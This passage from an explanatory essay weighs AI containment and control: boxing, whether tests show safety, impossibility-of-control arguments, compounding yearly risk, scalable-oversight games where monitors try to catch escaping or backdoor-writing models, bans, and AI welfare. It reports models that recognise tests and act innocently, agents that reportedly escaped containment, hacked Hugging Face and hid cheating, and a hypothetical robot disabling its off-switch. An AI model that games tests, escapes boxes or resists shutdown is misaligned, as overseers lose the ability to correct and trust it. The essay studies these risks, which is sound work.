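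Turchin (2021) takes a similar view, borrowing the idea of several levels of defence from nuclear power plants. He considers confinement a poor solution by itself but thinks that, as an additional measure, it could stop some treacherous AIs.

Each barrier makes the developers' work harder, and they may respond by weakening it. Babcock and colleagues worry that a container could be so inconvenient that a researcher disables something essential to get around a limitation. Even a computer cut off from the internet may not stay that way, because developers may accidentally connect it while fixing a technical problem.

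Competition adds to this pressure. Babcock and colleagues judged in a 2016 paper that the existing proposals for containing a superintelligence were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. A lighter container that developers use may well prevent more harm than a stronger one that they reject. But they would be tempted to drop even the lighter container once a rival got ahead without one.

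So far, developers have mostly chosen usefulness over confinement. By late 2026, widely used AI agents could browse the internet, send messages and operate other software. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, including some in which the agents had gone beyond what they were supposed to do.

### Whether passing a test shows that a system is safe

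Containing an AI during testing is worthwhile only if the tests are informative. Babcock and colleagues themselves expect that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. For much the same reason, Bostrom dismissed good behaviour in a box as useless evidence.

How useful a test is depends on how well hostile systems can hide their hostility. Suppose developers consider a system equally likely to be harmless or hostile, and a harmless system always passes their test. If a hostile system always passes too, developers learn nothing from a pass, and the chance that the system is hostile remains 50%. If hostile systems fail 30% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 41%. If they fail 90% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 9%.

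Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence, which could presumably hide its intentions well. Tests of weaker systems can be much more informative, and a failed test is a warning at any level of ability. Babcock and colleagues want containers that stop an AI from removing its tripwires or inspecting them in detail, which would make it harder for the AI to know what to avoid. But developers who test a weak system and then release a stronger successor assume that the successor has the same dispositions and hasn't become better at hiding them.

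Better tests also can't entirely remove the difference in incentives between the box and the world. A hostile system in a secure box has little to gain from attacking people, because the attack would fail and reveal its intentions. After release, the same attack might well succeed. Testers could try to make the system believe it had already been released, but a superintelligence might see through the deception.

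Yampolskiy proposed never releasing the system. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his 2010 argument, Chalmers doubted that this would be wise if people had reason to believe the system was benign. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined superhuman AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. To follow this advice, people would need evidence of good intentions that a hostile system couldn't fake, and they can't get that just by watching the system in a box.

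## Whether control of any kind can be guaranteed for good

A system that passes every test without deception may still become dangerous years later, after many updates and in circumstances that nobody tested. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that no safeguard, including a box, a proof or a carefully chosen goal, can rule this out for a superintelligence. In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and concludes that it can't do so with certainty. People can aim for "safer AI", but he thinks partial safety isn't enough when a failure could kill everyone.

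This claim covers alignment as well as containment, so it is much broader than the theorem about detecting harm. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an essay by Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt, gives a short version of the argument. To control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. The essay concludes that the general control problem has no solution because people can do none of these reliably.

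### Four kinds of control

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what the car does next:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
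- Under delegated control, it waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of these provides both safety and control. Explicit control, for example, is dangerous on a highway. He also describes a paradox in the order "Disobey!": an AI ends up disobeying whether it follows the order or not. Haider repeats the argument and compares such orders to the unprovable statements in Gödel's theorem.

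The paradox of the order "Disobey!" shows only that some orders can't be followed. A perfectly obedient soldier couldn't follow it either, but we wouldn't say the army had lost control of him. The paradox doesn't affect containment, because a box doesn't work by giving the AI orders. The comparison with Gödel is also loose, because his sentence is true but unprovable in a given formal system, whereas no action satisfies the order "Disobey!"

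Yampolskiy objects to delegated control because, he argues, a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values differed from ours, so it would end up imposing its values on us. But a doctor can share a patient's wish to recover and still give useful advice, because the doctor knows more about the disease. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he says that people have no control if an AI decides everything, even if they are safe.

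He treats implicit and aligned control as mixtures that trade safety against control and guarantee neither. But a mixture need not have the faults of both extremes. For example, a car that pulls onto the shoulder when told to stop has obeyed the order and stopped in a safe place.

People may also give malicious orders, so Yampolskiy thinks leaving them in control is unsafe too. Builders can reduce this danger by blocking a few actions no matter who orders them. For example, if a DNA synthesizer blocks all orders for smallpox DNA, its users lose very little control.

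### Unpredictable moves with predictable results

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that no person can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

At most, this shows that people can't predict every decision a superintelligence makes. Anyone can predict that a helpful superintelligence will answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, makes an exception for simple, closed domains in which people may already know the best play.

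The entry also explains how people can predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. Deep Blue was the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't foresee its exact moves, because then they could have played as well as it did, but they knew it would try to win. Suppose a weak player estimates the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. When a move surprises the player, it is probably brilliant if Deep Blue made it and a blunder if RandomBlue did.

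Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires knowing its goal. If a superintelligence had a bad goal, we would similarly predict that people lose. But a beginner can predict some things without considering goals. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a chess program won't reach out and upset the board. The program has no arm, so this prediction holds however well it plays. Boundary enforcement relies on such predictions.

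Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict an AI system's overall outcome without predicting its steps, but he still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. His best reason is that most routes to a goal have harmful side effects. Predicting that a system will cure a disease is therefore not enough, because people also need to know what it won't do in the process. They may be able to learn this from the limits on its actions, even if they don't know which route it will take.

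Chaos limits prediction in another way, because tiny uncertainties about the present can grow until exact forecasts fail. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines chaos with incompleteness to argue that, in general, no agent that reasons by computation can determine how far ahead it can predict. AI Impacts notes that statistical predictions often remain possible. Chaos would also prevent a superintelligence from calculating exactly how a complicated escape plan would unfold.

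### Verifying an answer without explaining it

Yampolskiy and Hunt reason that people who can't explain or predict an AI's choices can't verify their own conclusions about it. Yet people can sometimes verify an AI's answer without knowing how the AI found it. Suppose an AI says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. A well-known test is to multiply B by a random column of 0s and 1s, multiply the result by A, and compare this with C times the same column. If C is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of revealing the error. As long as the AI can't foresee the random columns, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty tests, even if the AI is hostile.

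*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same principle to conversations with language models. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. As with proof checkers, the difficulty is finding such checks for a claim like "this plan will harm nobody".

Yampolskiy and Hunt would object that this gives only probabilistic confidence, which they consider unacceptable when so much is at stake. But further tests can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, and eventually less of a danger than faulty hardware.

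### What Löb's theorem rules out

Haider bases a stronger claim about verification on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let S be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □A for "S can prove A". Löb's theorem states:

If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can prove A itself. Take A to be the false statement 0 = 1. If S could prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, it could also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true", because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. S could then prove 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

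Haider takes A to be "this AI is safe" and assumes that an AI verifying itself must prove □A → A. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove A even if the AI were unsafe, so Haider concludes that S can't reliably prove its own safety. The assumption is wrong because S has to prove A to verify the AI, not □A → A, and if S proves only truths, it can't prove A when A is false. If A were "this circuit adds correctly", the same reasoning would show that nobody can verify an adding circuit, but we can verify one by checking eight cases.

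Löb's theorem creates a problem when a system has to approve its successor. In Haider's example, Deep Thought 1 acts only if it can prove that the action has good consequences, and it has to design a more advanced successor, Deep Thought 2. Suppose Deep Thought 2 follows the same rule and both use the formal system S. Deep Thought 1 can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs to prove that any action Deep Thought 2 proves to be good really is good. For each action, this means proving □A → A, where A is "this action is good" and □A is "S proves A". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for every action only if it also proves that every action is good, including harmful ones.

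*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports a related result by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. In a chain of such systems, each can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. A successor with a weaker logic can still be more intelligent. For example, Deep Thought 2 could think a million times faster and know far more while using a slightly weaker logic. Builders who wanted a hundred generations could start with a logic strong enough to be weakened slightly each time.

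There are other ways around the difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Builders could do this by keeping the proof checker fixed. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent must already trust its logic without proof to use it, and can extend that trust to another agent's proofs. This means giving up on proving everything, as people do when they trust the logic behind Lean.

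Löb's theorem can even help programs to cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers two programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Both do cooperate, although the setup looks circular. Let C be "both programs cooperate". If C is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so C is true. This reasoning proves □C → C, so by Löb's theorem C is provable, and both programs cooperate. Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, so the full argument uses a version of the theorem for such proofs.

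### Control as a feedback loop

*The Control Problem*, an online essay from 2023, approaches the question through physics and evolution. It describes control as a loop in which a controller detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares that with the desired outcome, and corrects the difference. Every step misses something, so some effects always escape control. The essay's central question is therefore whether the amount of control possible is at least the amount necessary. This is a better question than whether control is complete, because incomplete control can be enough, as when a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking the air molecules in it.

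The essay argues that control would be insufficient for learning machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. Some components would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that helped more such components exist, and these would spread over time. Machines also need conditions that people can't survive, such as the temperatures above 1,400 °C used to make chips. The essay concludes that the machinery would eventually make the earth uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals it started with. It credits the argument to Forrest Landry, who estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

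One reader replied that this scenario is plausible but not logically necessary, since the machines could move elsewhere in the solar system or live in symbiosis with us. Small errors can also be kept from accumulating. Each component of a digital computer, for example, turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean 0 or 1, so noise doesn't build up over billions of steps.

The essay answers that correction removes only the faults it detects and leaves the others to multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. But this can happen only if undetected variants can copy themselves, and the essay assumes that the machinery no longer needs people for that. A confined system that depends on people for chips and electricity doesn't meet that assumption. The argument is a good reason not to let machines run their entire supply chain, but it doesn't show that containment must fail before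 machines run all of it.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy points out that nobody has proved the general control problem can be solved, and thinks researchers should settle this before investing in solutions. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says the most complex software ever written would need to have no bugs on the first try and none for the next hundred years or more.

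Perpetual motion is impossible because the conservation of energy applies to every machine. Nobody knows of a similar law that applies to every method of control, so comparing guaranteed control to perpetual motion assumes the conclusion it is meant to support. The requirement of no bugs is also too strong. Control requires only that no bug lead to an irreversible disaster, and a program full of bugs can still be harmless if a reliable barrier limits what it can do.

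In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments in such interviews into their premises. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks these risks are manageable. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't settle such questions, though evidence could.

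The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Yampolskiy and Hunt also want companies to prove that their products are safe before releasing them. Given the size of the risk, this is a sensible rule for companies to follow while the question remains open, but it doesn't answer the question.

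Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from many fields and treats them as cumulative evidence. He is right that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable subproblem, but he has to show that control requires solving the unsolvable problems he cites. In control theory, for example, a system is controllable only if signals can move it into every possible state. A train isn't controllable in this sense because its driver can't steer it into the field beside the track, and this limit makes its passengers safer.

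He also cites a theorem that any regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the cap on a medical pump keeps every dose within the limit without modelling the software that requests the dose.

Some limits also apply to combinations of tools. Checking algorithms run together form a single algorithm, so no set of them can detect harm in every case. But boundary enforcement doesn't rely on them, so adding it can prevent harm that they all missed.

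### How small risks accumulate

Yampolskiy has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem. He accepts that people can keep up with AI for a while, but argues that they can't do so indefinitely. A safeguard that is very likely to work in any given year may still be almost certain to fail eventually.

Let *p* be the chance that control fails irreversibly in a given year, assuming it has lasted until then. If *p* stays constant, the chance that people still have control after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, define the "control half life" as the time until this chance falls to 50%.

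| Yearly risk | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of failure within 1,000 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,931 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 693 years |
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 69 years |

According to Engels and colleagues, American regulators want the yearly risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below 0.01%. But no constant risk above zero is low enough if control has to last forever. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes Yampolskiy's doubt that anyone could build a device that guarantees "that the new iteration is just as safe" as the last. Even that device wouldn't guarantee permanent control if each iteration carried the same small risk.

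The total can stay bounded if the risk falls fast enough, because the chance of ever losing control is at most the sum of the yearly risks. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and then falls by a twentieth every year. The sum is

1% + 0.95% + 0.9025% + … = 1% ÷ 0.05 = 20%

The exact chance of ever losing control is about 18%, the same as for twenty years at a constant 1%.

If the risk falls more slowly, control may be certain to fail eventually but unlikely to fail on any timescale that matters. Suppose the risk in year *n* is 1% divided by *n*. The sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so control eventually fails. But the chance of failure is only about 5% after a century, and it takes about 7 × 10^29 years to reach 50%.

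A risk estimate may also reflect doubt about whether the design is safe, rather than an independent chance of failure each year. Suppose experts think a system is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% chance of failing each year. Their estimate for the first year is 1%. An independent 1% risk each year would give a 63% chance of failure within a century, but here the chance is 43%, and it never exceeds 50% however long the system runs. Each year without a failure makes it more likely that the system is the safe kind, though this would be weak evidence if a hostile system would wait for a good opportunity to act.

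### What could make the risk fall

Some safeguards, such as a correct proof checker, don't wear out, though their specifications may stop matching the world. Engineers can also learn from failures they survive, as airlines have from crashes. Yampolskiy objects that people get no second chance with a superintelligence. If he is right, engineers will have to learn from smaller incidents, such as an attack that gets through one barrier but not the next.

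Engels and colleagues point out that people can also take the risk less often. If the danger comes from replacing the system with a more capable one, and each replacement has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, replacing it every year gives a 63% chance of disaster over a century, while replacing it once a decade gives a less than 10% chance.

Other changes would increase the risk. Each new system may be better at finding flaws in the safeguards, and more developers may build such systems. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even proving a system safe doesn't solve this problem, because somebody could remove its safeguards, or build an unsafe system independently, and distribute copies that nobody can recall. Whether the yearly risk falls therefore depends on competition and politics as well as engineering, so mathematics alone can't settle the question.

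### How often weaker systems can supervise stronger ones

The risk will also depend on whether supervision keeps up as AI improves. In scalable oversight, people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well this works using four games in which one language model, the "Guard", tries to stop another, the "Houdini", from evading oversight.

They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of games. They then measured how the models' skill as Guard or Houdini varied with general ability, and used the fitted trends to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 points higher.

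| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after two AIs argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

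The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted Guard supervises a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Smaller gaps between systems make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the game favours the Guard, but that a single step appears best when the game favours the Houdini.

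Greater capability favored different sides in different games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models did better as Guards but not as Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, more capable models benefited more as attackers than as auditors, mainly because their backdoors worked more often. The backdoors that worked were no harder to notice.

These percentages do not estimate the chance that people would keep control of a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping. The researchers tested single steps of supervision and calculated the results for several steps, although real failures might depend on one another. The Guards also had to rely on judgement, without a proof checker or a barrier to block forbidden actions.

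Even so, success rates like these would be far too low if every failure were irreversible. At a success rate of 13.5%, people would probably lose control at the first attempt. Supervision by judgement would have to become far more reliable, or people would need other safeguards that made its failures recoverable.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for supervising agents while they work. It uses conformal techniques, which typically use earlier cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the earlier ones, but a hostile system might deliberately behave differently. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

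## Whether containment is needed at all

The limits of proofs, boxes and supervisors matter only if people will one day have a superintelligence and a reason to contain it. Some critics think alignment makes containment pointless. Others doubt that a dangerous superintelligence will ever exist, and some want governments to stop anyone from building one. A few philosophers worry about what confinement would do to the system.

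### Whether alignment makes the box redundant

One argument against containment is that a box makes no difference, because an aligned superintelligence would do no harm outside it and a misaligned one would find a way out of any box. On this argument, builders should put their effort into alignment.

People often reply that nobody can yet tell which kind of system they have, and there is good evidence for this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects examples in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. One is a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which AI systems recognised tests and behaved innocently to pass them. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Reed, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence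 that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

But not knowing whether a system is aligned is a reason to box it only if the box has some chance of holding a misaligned one. If a box is useless with both kinds of system, it is also useless to someone who can't tell them apart. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned and would cause a disaster if it were free. A box that holds such a system one time in ten lowers the risk of disaster from 20% to 18%.

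How likely a container is to work depends on the system inside it. The dilemma involves a superintelligence determined to escape, but developers also test many weaker systems, which is why Babcock and colleagues want containers even if they are imperfect. A system can also be misaligned without trying to escape. For example, an AI that buys supplies for a hospital may waste money every day because its goal was badly chosen, yet never look for a flaw in its spending limit.

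In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. The escape is evidence that boxes fail, as the dilemma assumes, and these systems were well short of superintelligence. But alignment had failed too, and a stronger box would have stopped the attack without anyone having to correct the agents' goals.

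An aligned system may still need containment, because it can share its operators' goals exactly and still be wrong about a fact, such as which valve is closed. A cap on a medical pump's dose, for example, protects patients from mistakes as well as from malicious software.

A box can increase the risk, however, by making people willing to run more dangerous systems. Suppose a company would never run an unconfined system that it thought had more than a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If it trusts a box that holds half the time, it might run a system with a 20% chance, and the risk of disaster would then be 10%, compared with at most 5% without the box.

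Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary supplement to alignment. Unless people intend to keep a superintelligence in its box forever, they will eventually have to rely on its motives. He is probably right about superintelligence if it can usually escape its box. But that isn't a reason to neglect containment while AI systems are weaker, as long as developers don't take more risks because they have a box.

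### Suleyman's case for containment first

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, puts containment before alignment. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he calls containment necessary and asks how people could contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter. He uses "contain" to mean secure and control the system, and "align" to mean make it care enough about people not to harm them. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to do both continually, and every company and government would have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety.

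In a post that LatestLY reported in January 2026, Suleyman urged the industry to secure containment before pursuing full alignment. He warned that the industry was blurring the difference between control and cooperation. A system whose goals turn out to be wrong may stop cooperating, but containment is supposed to work even then. It is therefore sensible to start with containment, because developers who attempt alignment first will make their early mistakes with nothing to limit the damage.

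Suleyman calls both containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. In December 2026 he emphasized alignment, according to International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026): "If we can't align it, we should not build it." Suleyman and Bostrom both want containment and alignment, but they differ over which one people should depend on while the other is unfinished. Suleyman would depend on containment first, which works only if containment can be made to hold.

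Suleyman wants to make containment easier by building superintelligent systems that each serve a particular field and have limited autonomy. He expects these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases, while human doctors solved at most about 20%.

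MAI-DxO is less narrow than it looks, because it coordinates language models that keep their general capabilities even when people use them for a narrow task. Suleyman also proposes an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, work and feel supported. It would have long private conversations with an enormous number of people, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that this is a powerful way to influence them. Limits on autonomy would still help, but they are a form of boundary enforcement and need the same careful work.

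Suleyman also acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. A company that accepts his limits could therefore lose to one that doesn't, much as Vinge predicted in 1993.

### Whether the dangerous agent will exist

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. They say humans have this drive because evolution favored it in a social species, whereas machines don't evolve that way and nobody has to give it to them.

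In an online debate with LeCun the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine could be dangerous without any wish for power or instinct to survive. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for fetching coffee, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off before it succeeds. If it leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it disables the person first, its expected score is 1. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the person if it can.

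LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would omit safeguards from the objective. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for disabling anyone would be enough. But this makes his objection a claim about alignment, because designers would need a suitable penalty for every serious harm that might be useful to a superintelligence, and there is no agreed definition of harm to put in the objective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a real case of what Russell described. As far as anyone has reported, their goal was to get answers to an assignment, not to gain power.

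Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but remained tools, and they reject treating AI as "a separate species" that may become superintelligent. Their thesis is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

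Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People give a system power by giving it access to things, and they can do this gradually. An AI that interpreted its orders in a disastrously literal way would fail at minor jobs long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. Bostrom's point about good behaviour in a box is an objection to this argument, since a system could do the minor jobs well in order to get the major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of deception speculative, but it has become less speculative since models began to recognise tests and behave accordingly.

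They would place many safeguards outside the AI. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the context needed to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan for fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them. For AI systems that act, they recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its job requires. Several of these are containment measures, so their objection is less to containment than to the assumption that the AI will be an opponent much cleverer than its engineers. If they are right, ordinary engineering can provide the containment needed.

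They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI outperformed elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is some evidence against this prediction. It doesn't refute the prediction, because people who change their minds about a policy are not acting against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not publicly abandoned the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called it "strange" that many readers had moved towards their view because GPT-5 alone had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't refute them. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still presented their thesis as one side of an ongoing dispute.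 The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few months later makes it harder to believe that human ability is near the ceiling in most intellectual work. It doesn't necessarily refute their argument about power, because proving theorems gives a system no control over factories or armies. The escape of the OpenAI agents is stronger evidence against that argument, because the agents gained access that nobody had decided to give them.

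### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

If people can't be sure of controlling a superintelligence, they could decide not to build one. *The Problem* (2024), from the nonprofit MIRI, describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build one with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and calls for an aggressive policy response. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes these conditions.

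In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Miotti heads ControlAI, which campaigns for laws prohibiting superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit it, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

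The theorem about detecting harm gives these proposals very little support, because it applies equally to laptops, and nobody considers it a reason to ban them. MIRI's argument concerns current methods, so it might no longer apply if methods improve. The conditions in the October 2025 call also imply that safe development may be possible. If scientists took "controllably" to require a perfect harm detector, they could never agree that anyone had met the condition, and the conditional prohibition would unintentionally become permanent. A permanent ban needs a stronger premise, such as Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely.

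A ban must also define what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than the usual definition of superintelligence, since a system only has to match people. It might cover models that people already use, depending on how a court read "broad range". The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that would be hard to test for safely.

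Instead of testing for intelligence, regulators could control what developers need to produce it. The podcast Clearer Thinking lists chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China as ways to gain time. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because inspectors can count chips without predicting what programs will do. But a limit on computing power goes out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit that was right today would be 32 times too high in five years.

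Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. International Business Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible", although he wants developers to slow down. Herrera (2026) notes in *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* that nobody has made clear what a pause would forbid or how anyone would monitor it. Companies that agree to slow down may also break American antitrust law unless the government consents, and President Trump has dismissed the concerns as exaggerated. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join the effort, citing liability and competition. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs are using a similar argument in a suit against four of his rivals.

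A ban that binds only careful developers could make matters worse. Suppose the first superintelligence would carry a 10% chance of disaster if a careful company built it and a 30% chance if a careless one did. A ban that stops only the careful company then lowers the risk only if the careless one has less than a one-in-three chance of building a superintelligence anyway. Supporters of a ban therefore need either an agreement that covers nearly everyone or a good reason to think the careless company couldn't succeed alone, such as its dependence on chips that only a few firms can make.

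The other drawback is losing whatever a superintelligence would have achieved. Suleyman argues that progress in health, energy and living standards will be much harder without AI. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths. Extinction would kill the more than 8 billion people alive today, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Whether delay would do that depends on how researchers use the time. Narrower systems could also supply some of the benefits in the meantime, though a broad pause on advanced AI would hold back some of those systems too.

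Containment would still be needed even if a ban succeeded. Developers can't measure exactly what a model can do until they have trained it, so a company working just below the legal limit might exceed it by mistake.

### Whether confinement could wrong the system

If a superintelligence had interests of its own, confining it might wrong it. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that safety researchers propose to constrain, deceive, monitor and alter AI systems, and that doing the same to humans or animals would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that protecting people from AI is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI systems that may matter morally.

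Moret's *AI Welfare Risks* (2025) argues that near-future systems may have welfare on all major theories of wellbeing, and that restricting their behaviour could harm them. On a theory that ties welfare to desires, containment harms a system only if it prevents something the system wants. A system content to answer questions would lose nothing if it could do nothing else. The systems that most need containing are those with strong desires to act in ways people forbid, so containment would also harm them most.

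Vinge's comparison with a prisoner shows how badly containment could harm a machine. If the machine thought a million times faster than its captors, and its experience of time sped up to match, waiting an hour for an operator to read its message would feel like waiting 114 years. Nobody knows whether any machine would experience time this way, or experience anything at all.

*Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Suleyman's view that AI systems "are not conscious" and that Anthropic's way of training its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, because training an AI to think of itself as a being with interests might give it reasons to resist people whether or not it is conscious. That would be a reason to train the AI differently, but it would not make mistreating it acceptable.

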